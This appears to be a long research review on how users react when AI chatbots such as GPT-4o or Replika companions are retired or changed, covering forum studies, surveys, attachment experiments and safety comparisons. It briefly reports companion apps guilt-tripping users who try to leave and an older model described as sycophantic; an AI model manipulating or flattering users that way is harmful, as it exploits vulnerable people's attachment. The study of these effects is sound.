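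Stephanie Johnson, a clinical psychologist, made a similar distinction when Quiroz-Gutierrez asked her about GPT-4o. She expected that healthy people might be fine without their favorite chatbot, but that those who depended on it for support could grieve as they would for a friend. Her view is a clinician's opinion rather than a research finding, but it matches the hypothesis that most users recover quickly and a vulnerable minority doesn't.

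Some people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-4o, even among those with AI companions whom Lee and colleagues surveyed. One found GPT-5 "not overblown" and much better for it. Another said that their companion had become clearer and more emotionally intelligent, and was "no longer mindlessly sycophantic". If OpenAI had left GPT-4o in place, these two might never have tried GPT-5.

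## What users' posts show before and after a model change

Posts on Reddit and X provide much larger samples than interviews do, and since users wrote them at the time, researchers can compare the weeks before a change with the weeks after it. But the number of posts doesn't measure how many people are unhappy, because one unhappy user may write dozens of posts, while someone who adjusts easily may write none.

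### Negative posts rose after both updates

Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and his colleagues made the most direct comparison, in a 2026 paper in *Nature Human Behaviour*. According to Boles, they collected 54,861 posts from Reddit forums about Replika and ChatGPT. The posts came from the 30 days before and after Replika's removal of erotic roleplay in 2023 and the launch of GPT-5 in 2025. The team classified each post as positive, neutral or negative, identified its main emotion, and recorded whether it expressed loss or mentioned mental health.

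The share of negative posts rose from 13 to 38 percent on the Replika forum and from 20 to 33 percent on the ChatGPT forum. Posts expressing sadness or anger about a loss also became more common. This fits an earlier analysis of the Replika change, *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024), which linked mourning to the feeling that the companion was no longer the same individual.

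The rise was larger on the Replika forum, perhaps because people use Replika for intimate relationships. But Replika also gave no warning, whereas ChatGPT's users knew that GPT-5 was coming, and subscribers got GPT-4o back within days. The difference between the forums therefore can't be attributed to attachment alone.

Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou (2026) found a similar rise after GPT-5. For *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement*, they collected 668,063 posts from 20 Reddit forums about AI and compared posts before and after each major release, using only posts that mentioned a single model. After GPT-5, the share of negative posts about OpenAI rose by 10.3 percentage points and the share of positive posts fell by 3.5. The negative share had been increasing for years, but only by about 0.12 points a week, or half a point over 30 days, so the long-term trend explains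 very little of either team's result.

New models don't usually get this reaction. After the average OpenAI release, positive posts rose by 0.9 points and negative posts fell by 0.5. When Anthropic released Claude 4, along with wider access to its coding tool, negative posts fell by 10.5 points.

The largest increase in negative posts, 16 points, followed the release of R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Many of those complaints came from newcomers, who hadn't lost a model they were attached to but kept running into errors and outages. A rise in negative posts therefore shows that people are unhappy, but they may not be grieving a lost model.

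Complaints about GPT-5 became less common after OpenAI released GPT-5.1 later that year. Rahimzadeh and colleagues call this a partial recovery. The new model may have helped, but subscribers had already regained access to GPT-4o, and some people had probably got used to the change.

The reaction was more gradual on a Reddit forum for people with AI partners. Lee and colleagues, the Toronto team that interviewed 13 such people, also scored the wording of 41,867 posts and comments for how pleasant and how in control it sounded. The average scores barely moved when GPT-5 came out, but both had been slowly rising before the release and slowly fell afterward.

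GPT-5 may not have caused all of that decline. In September, ChatGPT also began moving emotional conversations to other models. The sample may have changed too, because the team started with the forum's highest-rated and newest posts, collected between October and December. The newest posts therefore all came from after the release, and everyday posts from before it may be underrepresented.

### How researchers decided what a post was about

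Three studies looked more closely at what people said about losing GPT-4o. Each sorted posts into categories, a process that researchers call coding.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied 1,482 English posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o, from 6 to 14 August 2025. Two people read every post and checked it against ten descriptions, such as treating the model as a companion. About 27 percent of the posts showed what Lai calls "relational attachment", 13 percent showed "instrumental dependency", and 6 percent showed both.

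Most posts in the instrumental dependency category seem to be about feeling respected and understood, though its name suggests relying on the model for work. The category appears to combine 143 such posts with 55 about productivity and one about making decisions. These add up to 199, slightly more than the 192 Lai reports for the category, since a few posts would fit two descriptions. Only 3.7 percent of all the posts were about productivity, so the category's 13 percent share greatly overstates how many people complained of losing a work tool.

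Wu collected 61,846 posts with the same hashtag, written by 6,270 accounts in 38 languages between August 2025 and March 2026. That was too many to read, so Wu wrote category definitions and had GPT-4o mini, a smaller model related to the disputed GPT-4o, use them to sort the posts. It classified 57,419 posts as clear enough to analyze and labeled each with a main theme where possible, up to two reasons for keeping GPT-4o, and any demands.

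About 40 percent of the posts in Wu's study gave a reason. The most common was trust or a continuing relationship, which 36.73 percent of those posts cited. That is about 15 percent of all posts (8,403 of 57,419). Lai's 27 percent for attachment is also a share of all posts, so the 15 percent is the fairer comparison. Wu's coding also required people to use the relationship as an argument for keeping the model, so it might not count someone who only said they were grieving.

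In *The GPT-4o Shock*, Naito (2025) compared 74 Japanese posts with 76 English ones from 8 and 9 August 2025. Naito and an OpenAI model coded the posts separately, and Naito settled the disagreements. Attachment was the main subject of 78 percent of the Japanese posts and 38 percent of the English ones.

Naito attributes the difference to culture, arguing that Japanese users see themselves more in terms of their relationships, but did not measure this. Part of the gap may come from the coding rules. Naito put ambiguous posts in the more emotional category, and posts with an ambiguous emotional tone were more common in Japanese. English posts contained more memes and jokes, which often went into a catch-all category. The rules probably don't explain the whole 40-point gap, so a company that monitors only English posts could misjudge how users elsewhere are reacting to a change.

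Researchers often measure agreement between coders with kappa, a statistic that is 0 if they agree no more often than chance and 1 if they always agree. Lai's coders reached 0.68 on whether a post treated the model as a companion. Another person recoded 200 of Wu's posts, and kappa between that person's labels and the majority label from five AI models was 0.62 for the trust and relationship reason. Wu has not yet tested the coding of themes and demands in this way.

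Naito reports a kappa of 0.82, but also says that the two coders disagreed on 27 of the 150 posts. That means they agreed on 82 percent, and correcting for chance would give a kappa of about 0.70, which is still reasonable. In all three studies, broad patterns are more reliable than small differences between categories.

### Losing the model and losing the choice

Some users grieved for GPT-4o, while others were angry about how OpenAI had removed it. One person in Lai's sample wished they could have said goodbye to their "best AI friend". Another compared OpenAI to a tyrannical parent snatching away a child's plate. Longer notice might have helped the first person, but the second wanted to decide for themselves.

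Lai tested whether losing a choice led people to protest about their rights. Lai used a computer to search the posts for phrases about lost choice, such as "no option", and words about rights, such as "democracy". Among posts with lost-choice phrases, 27.7 percent also contained rights language, compared with 14.9 percent of the others. Among the 31 posts with the strongest phrases, such as "forced", the share was 52 percent. Words of grief and betrayal did not show a clear increase.

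Lai concludes that the loss of choice turned individual complaints into a collective protest. The posts can't establish that, because all of them already used the protest's hashtag. The word lists for lost choice and for rights also seem to overlap. "Removed without consent" counted as a lost-choice phrase and "consent" as a rights word, so one phrase could put a post in both groups.

The human coders' judgments are better evidence that choice mattered. Lai reports that the word search found only 10.5 percent of the posts in which the coders saw a loss of choice. That figure and the search's other error rates imply that the coders saw one in about 660 posts, or 45 percent. These include mild complaints, such as that the model had "suddenly changed". In about 340 posts, or 23 percent, users said more directly that they had lost a choice.

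| Study | Attachment | Practical help | Choice, rights or the company's conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lai, 1,482 English posts | 27 percent | 4 percent mentioned productivity | 45 percent, including mild complaints |
| Wu, 57,419 posts in many languages | 15 percent gave it as a reason | 5 percent gave personal support or shared work as a reason | 32 percent had this as their main theme |
| Naito, 76 English posts | 38 percent | Not coded separately | 8 percent |
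| Naito, 74 Japanese posts | 78 percent | Not coded separately | 1 percent |

The studies found that many people who posted were attached to GPT-4o and few wrote about practical help, but they differ on how many were angry at the company. Naito gave each post only one category, so a post that expressed both grief and anger could not be counted under both. Naito also covered only the first two days, when the shock was fresh and people had barely begun to organize a protest.

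The largest theme in Wu's sample was OpenAI's response and whether users could trust the company, at 15.3 percent of posts. Experiences with GPT-4o came second at 14.9 percent. The gap is only 239 posts, about as many as 24 average accounts posted, so it doesn't show that the company's conduct mattered more to users.

In Wu's data, users wanted OpenAI to explain its decisions or take responsibility for them in 46 percent of the posts containing demands, and wanted access to GPT-4o in 42 percent. They asked for compensation or a similar remedy in only 1 percent.

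Users gave different reasons for their two main demands, accountability and access. When they demanded accountability, they cited users' rights in 38 percent of posts and trust or a relationship with the model in only 9 percent. When they demanded access, they cited each reason in 25 percent of posts. A company might therefore calm much of the anger by consulting users and explaining its decision, but do little for those who are grieving.

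Users protested the final retirement in February 2026 even though OpenAI gave more notice than it had before the first removal in August 2025, and posting peaked around the second removal. This comparison isn't a fair test of whether notice reduces protest, because by February the protesters had been organizing for six months and OpenAI was not offering to bring the model back.

More notice wouldn't satisfy people who think the replacement is worse. Nearly half of the posts that asked for a fairer transition also complained that no other model was an adequate substitute. Rahimzadeh and colleagues recommend keeping established models available during a transition, and Naito recommends a short period of overlap. Neither study tested whether its recommendation reduces grief or anger.

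### What posts can't show about people

#### Who posts

All the posts in Lai's and Wu's samples used a hashtag for people who wanted to keep GPT-4o. Someone who preferred GPT-5 had little reason to use that hashtag, so the samples can help explain why people protested, but they can't show what share of ChatGPT users were upset.

The protesters may also have used ChatGPT differently from most users. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations in which only 1.9 percent of messages were about relationships or personal reflection.

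The forums De Freitas studied were not limited to protesters, but a rise in negative posts doesn't necessarily mean that more people were unhappy. Suppose a forum gets 100 posts a day and 20 are negative. If the people who write those 20 start posting twice as often and nobody else changes, 40 of the forum's 120 daily posts are negative. The negative share has risen from 20 to 33 percent, as it did on the ChatGPT forum, even though nobody has changed their mind. At Replika, the people writing negative posts would have had to post about four times as often, so this explanation is less likely there.

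#### Heavy posters

The 1,482 posts in Lai's dataset came from 381 accounts. The ten most active accounts wrote 28 percent of the posts, and one account wrote 79 in nine days, while more than half of the accounts posted only once. The accounts in Wu's dataset averaged about ten posts each.

Counting each account once would give a better idea of how many people held each view. Researchers could also check whether the results change when they leave out the most active accounts. Even then, an AI may have written or helped to write some of the Reddit posts, and Rahimzadeh and colleagues note that they can't reliably tell which ones.

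#### Words are not diagnoses

Among posts that expressed loss of an attachment, about 20 percent on the Replika forum and 15 percent on the ChatGPT forum also mentioned mental health, using words such as "depressed", "suicide" or "can't cope". These are percentages of the posts about loss, not of all posts or users, and a mention of mental health does not show that the user became ill. If a tenth of all posts on the ChatGPT forum expressed this kind of loss, those that also mentioned mental health would make up 1.5 percent of the forum's posts.

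People can also use these words without describing a reaction to the update. One person in Lai's sample wrote that GPT-4o had saved them from anxiety and depression. A word count would include that post, although the person was describing help they had received, not how they were coping without the model. De Freitas told Boles that the study captured signs in people's language, not clinical assessments.

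People on a companion app's forum may write about depression even when the model has not changed. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) compared Replika users' posts on Reddit with those of similar people who did not use AI companions. The study covered nearly 2,000 active users, according to Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time*. In the year after they first mentioned Replika, users' posts contained more signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts than the comparison group's. To show that an update caused harm, researchers would need to find an increase in these signs beyond any that was already under way.

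Even so, companies should take posts about suicide seriously, however few there are.

#### Short follow-up

Naito covered two days of posts, Lai nine days and De Freitas's team 30 days after each update. Wu covered eight months, but only about six weeks of that came after the final retirement, and Wu did not track how individual users' posts changed. A user who stops posting may have recovered, left ChatGPT or become too depressed to write.

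The year-long Replika comparison offers a better study design. Researchers could identify people who regularly discussed GPT-4o before OpenAI announced its retirement, match them with similar users of a chatbot that did not change, and read both groups' posts for a year. This would still miss people who never post, but it could show whether the distress lasted and whether it was greater than in the comparison group.

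### What 0.1 percent of users means

OpenAI had much better data on how many people used GPT-4o. Its figure of 0.1 percent of users a day means 100,000 people if the company was counting 100 million users, and 500,000 if it was counting 500 million. Either number is far larger than the 6,270 accounts in Wu's sample, so even among people who still chose GPT-4o, most probably never joined the protest on X.

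The daily figure also leaves out people who used the model less often. If each person used it every other day, 100,000 daily users would mean 200,000 people in total.

Counting free users, who couldn't choose GPT-4o, can greatly lower the share of users who chose it. If 5 percent of 100 million users paid, the 100,000 people who chose GPT-4o would be 2 percent of the 5 million who could, 20 times the share that OpenAI gave. Some paying users also lacked access, at least at first. One person in Lai's sample had a Teams account, a plan for workplaces, and couldn't use GPT-4o when other subscribers got it back.

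The default setting also lowers the share of users who choose an older model. After August 2025, ChatGPT used a newer model unless a subscriber selected GPT-4o. Someone who slightly preferred GPT-4o might not bother to switch, and someone who didn't follow the news might not know it had returned. The share therefore mostly reflects people who like the older model enough to look for it, and can't show how many would have picked it if ChatGPT had offered both models side by side.

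The figure still supports OpenAI's argument that most people had moved on from GPT-4o. In the example above, 98 percent of those who could have chosen it used another model on a given day, and some of them may have preferred the newer models.

Someone who used GPT-4o once to polish an email and someone who talked to it for five hours each count as one daily user. OpenAI could instead have reported how many subscribers with access chose the model on most days of the previous month, and how long they spent with it. Those figures would give a better idea of how many people might need help with the change, though they would not measure grief.

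## Surveys and experiments on attachment, trust after updates and the option to go back

Forum posts show how some users reacted to a change, but researchers reading them can't vary the change or question people who didn't post. Surveys can ask everyone who takes part the same questions. Experiments can randomly assign people to different updates, which makes it much easier to tell what caused a reaction. But the main experiments on losing an AI companion were less realistic, because participants only imagined the loss.

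### How close users feel and what they expect to mourn

De Freitas and colleagues surveyed 101 people from Reddit's Replika forums. Each participant rated eight relationships, including a colleague, a close friend, a close family member, a favorite app and their Replika. They said how much they could count on each one, how satisfied they were with it, and which of seven pairs of overlapping circles best showed how close it was. Replika scored above a close friend on all three measures, and only family scored higher.

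Most of these users paid for a monthly subscription, and 37 percent saw their Replika as a partner. They also felt about as close to colleagues and acquaintances as to apps and brands, so Replika's high rank may partly reflect how distant they felt from other people. Users of a general-purpose assistant ranked it below their human relationships, according to HBS AI Institute's *The Attachment Science Behind AI Companions*. Most people affected by a model change in ChatGPT are probably more like this second group.

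People don't always use a chatbot the way its label suggests. *She's Like a Person but Better* (2025), which combines a survey of 204 people with 30 interviews, describes heavy users who confided in ChatGPT and others who used Replika as a writing assistant. Some users formed deep attachments while denying that the chatbot had "real" human qualities.

Psychologists disagree about whether "attachment" is the right word for users' bonds with AI companions. De Freitas argues that these users show the four usual signs of attachment: they want to stay close, feel distress at separation, seek comfort under stress, and draw enough security from the relationship to get on with life. Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, reports on a review of 12 studies. The reviewers accept that these bonds can be meaningful but think the studies fall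 short of showing true attachment or a distinct addiction. A company can find out whether users will miss a model without settling this dispute.

De Freitas and colleagues asked another 120 Replika users how much they would mourn if each of seven things ceased to exist. Replika's chief executive helped recruit them through the company's official forums. On a 100-point scale, expected mourning averaged 64 for Replika, 75 for a pet and 47 for a favorite brand. Replika also scored above a favorite app, car, voice assistant and game character. It was 0.57 standard deviations (a measure of how much people's answers vary) above the brand and 0.45 below the pet. Researchers often count a gap of 0.5 as medium.

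Participants expected to be equally disappointed by losing Replika and losing their favorite app, at about 75 points each, but they expected to mourn Replika more. A company that asks users only whether a change disappointed them could therefore mistake grief for ordinary annoyance.

Expected mourning was more closely related to how much time people spent with something (about 17 percent of the variation) than to what kind of thing it was (about 6 percent). Hours of use might therefore help a company find people who need support during a replacement, although someone can also spend hours using a chatbot for spreadsheets without becoming attached to it.

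### Offering the old version back

De Freitas and colleagues then tested the remedy that Replika had offered in March 2023, a return to the earlier version. They asked 320 users of various companion apps to imagine an update, and randomly assigned each user to one version of the scenario. Half read that the companion thought and acted as before. The other half read that it had turned cold, lost interest in deep conversation and rejected their attempts to spend time together. Some in each half also read that the company would let them go back to the original companion.

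| Average expected mourning, out of 100 | No option to go back | Option to go back |
|---|---|---|
| Companion unchanged | 8.5 | 16.2 |
| Companion turned cold | 50.6 | 39.0 |

The option to go back reduced mourning over a cold companion by 11.7 points, or 23 percent, a small to medium effect (0.44 standard deviations). Even with the option, people whose companion had turned cold rated the feeling that it was no longer the same individual at 70 out of 100, compared with 23 when nothing had changed.

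The option also slightly increased mourning, by 7.7 points, among people whose companion had not changed, perhaps because an offer to restore the "original" implied a hidden difference. If these figures applied to a real update, the offer would reduce average mourning only if about 40 percent or more of users found the new version cold. But the average is a poor guide, because the people the offer helped started out far more upset than the people it unsettled. A company could avoid much of the problem by putting the old version in a settings menu and explaining what had changed.

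An option to go back could have other drawbacks. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) hypothesizes that people who can reset a companion to an earlier state might do so whenever something goes wrong, and never learn to repair a relationship. This concern applies more to resetting a companion at will than to a single choice after an update.

### Identity discontinuity as the cause of mourning

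De Freitas and colleagues propose that identity discontinuity, this feeling that the companion is no longer the same individual, explains why an update leads to mourning:

update → identity discontinuity → mourning

They tested this with a mediation analysis, which estimates how much the update increased the feeling of discontinuity and how closely that feeling was related to mourning, then multiplies the two. In the cold-companion experiment, the path through discontinuity accounted for about 31 points of mourning (95 percent range: 23 to 39), nearly the whole difference between the cold and unchanged companions.

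This evidence is weaker than the evidence for the effect of the update itself. The researchers randomly assigned the updates but could not assign the feeling of discontinuity. Participants answered the questions about discontinuity and mourning on the same page, so someone who was upset might have been more willing to say that the companion was gone. Rejection also hurts when it comes from someone who is plainly the same person.

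In a second experiment, De Freitas and colleagues tested whether improvements could cause the same loss. They gave 302 users of companion apps one of three descriptions. One group read that nothing had changed, and another that the companion now understood language and emotional context much better. The third read that it could talk with thousands more people at once, and was currently talking with over 8,000 others and deeply in love with over 600 of them.

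| Imagined update | Identity discontinuity, out of 100 | Expected mourning, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 18.4 | 13.9 |
| Better understanding | 45.7 | 21.4 |
| In love with hundreds of others | 57.2 | 40.0 |

Participants agreed that both new versions were technically more capable. Mourning still rose by one standard deviation when the companion loved other people, and by 0.36 standard deviations when it understood more. Added features can therefore cause a sense of loss, although few companies would announce an upgrade in terms as hurtful as saying that the companion loves other people.

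The middle row also suggests that discontinuity only partly explains mourning. Better understanding raised discontinuity by 27 points but mourning by only 7.5. The mediation analysis attributed an increase in mourning of about 15 points to discontinuity, twice the actual increase. Something else about the update must have offset roughly half of that effect, most likely that people welcomed a companion that understood them better. A user may feel that a new model is someone else and still be fairly content with it.

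*Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* (Ru, 2026) offers a theory of which changes make users feel that a companion is no longer the same one. Ru proposes that users give more weight to the features they recognize the companion by, such as a shared joke or its way of responding to bad news, rather than counting how many features have survived.

Research on people caring for a spouse with dementia gives this some indirect support. Ru cites a study by Lewis and Riley in which carers were more likely to feel that the relationship had changed if their spouse had trouble communicating or behaved in challenging ways. The spouse's overall cognitive decline made no significant difference. In an older experiment with artificial characters that moved between bodies, a character's memory of earlier interactions affected how competent it seemed but did not by itself persuade people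 that it was the same individual. The experiment was too short to show how much years of shared memories would matter.

Ru's theory is about robots and other AI with a body, and nobody has tested it directly. A chatbot company could check its predictions that users will accept a change more easily if they helped choose it, and that a series of small updates could eventually break the sense of identity even if each one seemed acceptable.

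### Imagined losses and real ones

People who imagine a loss often overestimate how long it will upset them, but they may underestimate it if they haven't noticed how much they rely on a chatbot. De Freitas and colleagues acknowledge that their descriptions may have drawn attention to changes that users would not have noticed otherwise. Reading a short description of a companion that has turned cold also can't reproduce weeks of trying to get the old one back, so these experiments can't show how long mourning lasts, whether people would use an option to go back to the old version, or whether anyone would become ill.

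Zhao and colleagues randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to stop using AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. Those who stopped for 14 days became slightly less lonely than the others, and the difference remained two weeks after they resumed using AI. They also met more people in person and spent more time socializing. Some said they had asked other people for help with tasks they would normally have given to AI.

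Losing access to AI can evidently be harmless, or even do some good. But 84 percent of these participants used AI mostly for productivity, and they had agreed to stop and knew they could return. Their experience is therefore little evidence of how someone would react to losing a companion for good. They also lost access to all AI assistants, whereas users whose model is replaced get another one straight away and may have less reason to call a friend.

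### How design creates attachment

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) ran two randomized trials with 3,534 British adults to test how much a chatbot's behavior contributes to users' attachment. This matters because, if lonely people are the ones who become attached, a company might argue that they were vulnerable before they opened the app.

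The researchers used a steering vector, a set of numbers added to a model's internal calculations to shift its behavior in one direction. Adding the vector made the model act warmer and more eager to form a relationship. It joked, claimed to have feelings and disclosed things about "itself". Subtracting the vector made the model cold and formal. They created five versions of Llama 3.1, an openly available model from Meta, at settings from −1 (coldest) to +1 (warmest).

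In the main trial, 2,028 people signed up to talk with one version of a model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The version, the topic (personal matters or British politics) and whether the model remembered earlier conversations were all assigned at random. The other 1,506 people had a single session and answered questions a month later.

#### Less appeal, more attachment

At first, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session the gap was 4 points, because ratings of the warm versions fell and ratings of the cold ones rose.

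Attachment, by contrast, increased. Each week, participants rated how sad they were that their conversations had finished. Sadness averaged 6 points higher with the warm versions. It rose over the month in every group, but faster with warmer models. People who talked to a warm version also became more interested in seeking AI companionship in future. Yet they came to feel less understood by the model, and four weeks with a warm version did not detectably improve their emotional or social health.

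Most of the increase in sadness came in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access. They were also about to lose paid work at £12 an hour, which could have made them a little sad too. Losing this income can't explain the difference between the warm and cold versions, because everyone received the same pay.

Kirk and colleagues also looked at individual trends. For 23 percent of participants, sadness at parting rose while their liking for the model fell, which the researchers treat as a possible sign of dependency. For every 23 people who got a warm version instead of a cold one, about one more showed this pattern. The difference was larger, one more in every 11, when people who had personal conversations with a warm version were compared with people who had political conversations with a cold one. The classification used only the direction of each trend, so it included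 people whose feelings had barely changed, and it is not a diagnosis.

In the final test, which came closest to a retirement, the researchers told participants that the servers would shut down and let them either leave at once or stay to say goodbye. Staying took time and earned no extra money, but 44 percent stayed. The odds of staying were twice as high after a month of conversations as after a single session, though the researchers had not randomly assigned participants to the trials. Among people who said goodbye to the coldest version, 15.8 percent felt more negative toward it afterward, compared with 2 to 3.5 percent for the other versions. A company that invites users to say goodbye should therefore check how the model responds.

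#### Who is responsible for the vulnerability

Kirk and colleagues assigned the versions at random, so the extra attachment to warm models came from the models' manner, not from differences in users' loneliness or personality. A company that makes a model warm therefore makes users more vulnerable to being hurt when it later replaces the model.

However, the model's warmth creates only part of the attachment. An average difference of 6 points is modest, and people also became sadder at parting from the cold versions. Talking about personal matters increased reliance on the model more than warmth did, and on an ordinary chatbot the user usually chooses the subject. The trial also lasted only a month and studied the general public, so it can't show how a year of use affects someone who is isolated, or what happens when a company replaces a warm model with a cold one.

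Attachment was strongest at a setting of +0.5 and weaker at +1, where the warmth seems to have put people off. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that newer ones were steadily more relationship-seeking. The typical 2025 model was equivalent to about +0.3, fairly close to the peak for attachment. Giving the model a memory had little effect on most outcomes, so adjusting the tone would probably do more to prevent attachment than withholding memory.

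Some companies also discourage people from leaving. The HBS AI Institute describes an audit of five major companion platforms in which all five used emotionally manipulative replies, such as guilt-tripping, when users signaled that they were about to leave. It would be unfair for a company that has done this to blame its users for finding the eventual separation difficult.

The most useful finding for replacing a model may be that people came to like the cold versions more over time. If the same happens with a cooler successor, complaints in the first week will overstate users' long-term dislike of it. That would fit the quick recovery of most therapy patients who changed therapists. But Kirk's participants had not recently lost a warmer model, and people who have may judge the new one more harshly.

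### Relationships without a natural end

Human relationships can end or fade when people move, quarrel, change priorities or die. Knox and colleagues point out that an AI companion doesn't age or move away, and that a company earning subscription fees has little reason to help users leave. Some users feel unable to stop using their companion. One Replika user quoted in the paper worried about what would happen to the companion if he could no longer talk to it, and avoided it for a day because he could see no solution.

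The relationship can still end without warning if the company closes the product or changes it beyond recognition. Knox and colleagues treat the lack of a natural ending and the risk of closure as separate harmful traits. Together they mean that many users must either end the relationship themselves, perhaps with guilt, or continue until the company ends it. A course of therapy is different because both people normally expect it to finish.

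Designers could give AI companions an ending. Knox and colleagues mention Tamagotchis, the digital pets of the 1990s, some of which grew up, found a partner and left. A companion could also become less demanding over time or reach the end of a story. In case they shut down, companies could take out insurance to keep the servers running or commit in a contract to releasing the code. Poonsiriwong and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that no platform had deliberately designed an ending for its companions.

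Knox and colleagues recognize that, under these proposals, users who have bonded with a companion may object vehemently if it is programmed to leave. An ending imposed by a designer could hurt as much as one imposed for financial reasons. The paper sets out causal hypotheses but does not test them. Researchers could test the one about endings by letting new users choose at the start whether their companion's story will have an end.

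### Learning a new model's mistakes

Replacing a model can also harm users who have no emotional bond with it, because what they have learned about the old model's mistakes may mislead them about the new one. This is the easiest part of a trust reset to measure.

In *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019), participants repeatedly decided whether to accept an AI system's advice and learned from experience when it tended to be wrong. The researchers then updated the system to a more accurate version. When the new version made errors on cases where people had learned to trust the old one, the person and the system together did worse.

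Two measures describe how far an update preserves what the old model got right:

compatibility score = cases both models get right ÷ cases the old model got right

negative flip rate = cases only the old model got right ÷ all cases

A negative flip is a case that the old model handled correctly and the new one gets wrong. For example, the old model might get 900 of 1,000 cases right and the new one 930, with 60 negative flips.

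| | New model right | New model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 840 | 60 | 900 |
| Old model wrong | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Total | 930 | 70 | 1,000 |

The compatibility score is 840 ÷ 900, or 93.3 percent, and the negative flip rate is 60 ÷ 1,000, or 6 percent. This compatibility score is close to the lowest possible for two models with these accuracies, even though it sounds high. Both models must be right on at least 830 cases, which would give a score of 92.2 percent. If their errors were unrelated, the expected score would be 93 percent, the same as the new model's accuracy. In this example, knowing where the old model failed therefore barely helps a user predict where the new one will fail.

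An update that makes a model more accurate can still hurt users who have learned where the old one fails. For example, a bookkeeper might use the old model to sort 1,000 expenses. She has learned to recognize the 100 it gets wrong and sorts those herself, getting 80 right, for a total of 900 + 80, or 980. The updated model gets 930 right on its own, but 60 of its errors are among the 900 answers she still accepts. If she keeps the same habits, her total falls to 840 + 80, or 920. A colleague who accepts every answer without checking goes from 900 to 930.

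The bookkeeper's loss is temporary if she can learn the new model's 70 mistakes. If she again gets 80 percent of those cases right, the total will be 930 + 56, or 986, only 6 more than before the update. Until she relearns, her old habits leave her with 60 fewer correct answers per 1,000 cases than before the update. If relearning takes 1,000 cases with no improvement along the way, she will need another 10,000 to make up the loss, and the model might be replaced again before then.

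Developers can reduce negative flips (cases the old model got right and the new one gets wrong) by penalizing them during training, though Bansal and colleagues found that this can lower overall accuracy somewhat. Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to language models in *MUSCLE*. They found negative flips after updates even when they trained the old and new models for a task in exactly the same way. An additional trained component reduced the flips by up to 40 percent, for example in the update from Llama 1 to Llama 2. Companies could also publish examples of negative flips so that users don't have to discover them one at a time.

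These measures work only where someone can say which answer is right. A user may have learned that a model gives good advice about her sister and poor advice about her medication, but much of the advice about her sister has no correct answer to score against. A compatibility score could still cover situations where a wrong reply would be dangerous, such as when a user's message hints at suicide.

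## Tests that compare old and new models on safety

People who lose a model they were attached to may still be safer with its successor. Testers can check this by giving both models the same difficult conversations and comparing their replies. The comparison can also reveal a safety regression, where the new model handles a risky situation worse than the old one. The models that came after GPT-4o did better in most such tests, but some of them handled particular risks worse than the models they replaced.

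### GPT-4o and two later models

*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) tested the complaint that newer models had lost GPT-4o's empathy. A clinical psychologist wrote 14 scenarios, eight about mental health and six about companionship. In each one, the user sends the same ten messages, whatever the model replies. The researchers ran every scenario five times with GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, which produced 210 conversations and 2,100 replies. o4-mini, a reasoning model, was included only because of a setup error. An AI judge scored each reply out of 10 on six measures.

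| Average score | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 | No |
| Crisis detection | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 | Yes |
| Advice safety | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 | Yes |
| Reliability | 8.93 | 8.77 | 8.67 | Yes |
| Consistency | 9.70 | 9.66 | 9.66 | No |
| Boundaries between user and AI | 9.91 | 9.83 | 9.89 | No |
| Weighted overall score | 9.07 | 9.14 | 9.20 | No |

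GPT-5-mini was better than GPT-4o at detecting when someone was in danger. It also gave advice more readily, including advice that a chatbot should leave to professionals, according to the scoring guide.

These differences could be large. In one scenario, a 17-year-old with a history of self-harm is in acute distress. GPT-4o averaged only 3.6 for crisis detection in its second and third replies, and it missed the crisis in two of the five runs. GPT-5-mini's average never fell below 7.8. GPT-4o's average for the whole conversation was 6.76, which makes its early failure look much milder than it was.

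In the other scenario, where the user has panic attacks, GPT-4o scored 9.68 for advice safety and GPT-5-mini scored 7.64. Every GPT-4o run scored higher than every GPT-5-mini run. Replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5-mini could therefore protect the teenager but lead to less safe advice for the person with panic attacks.

Each of these results comes from only five runs per model, and they are among the most striking across 14 scenarios and six measures. The overall averages are more reliable because they use 70 conversations per model.

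### Weaknesses of the study

The judging software, EmpathyC, belongs to a company that the first author founded, and nobody has yet checked its scores against clinicians' ratings. Keeman and Keeman cite research in which apologetic wording strongly affected the ratings given by AI safety judges. A model that expresses concern in the right phrases could therefore score well without helping anyone. However, the researchers had expected GPT-4o to score best on empathy, so the results don't simply reflect their expectations.

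The models also differed from the ones most people used. The study used an August 2024 version of GPT-4o through OpenAI's API, but OpenAI had updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT several times before users began protesting. The tested version had no memory of the user, and its system prompt said that it was not a therapist. GPT-5-mini is a small model, whereas most ChatGPT use had moved to GPT-5.2 by the time OpenAI retired GPT-4o. The teenager's messages were also scripted, so they continued regardless of the model's replies, whereas a real teenager might stop talking after a cold reply.

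The empathy result doesn't prove that users were wrong about what they had lost. The judge scored how well a reply recognized and validated feelings, and all three models had a median of 9, which left little room for differences. It did not score spontaneity, shared jokes or a familiar persona, which were among the things people with AI companions had missed.

Keeman and Keeman suggest that GPT-4o's replies varied more and that people remembered the best ones, but their data support this only weakly. GPT-4o's empathy scores were slightly more spread out than GPT-5-mini's, but o4-mini's were the most spread out, and that model had no comparable following. The researchers attribute this to how few people used o4-mini for company.

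### The case for retiring GPT-4o

#### The update that OpenAI withdrew

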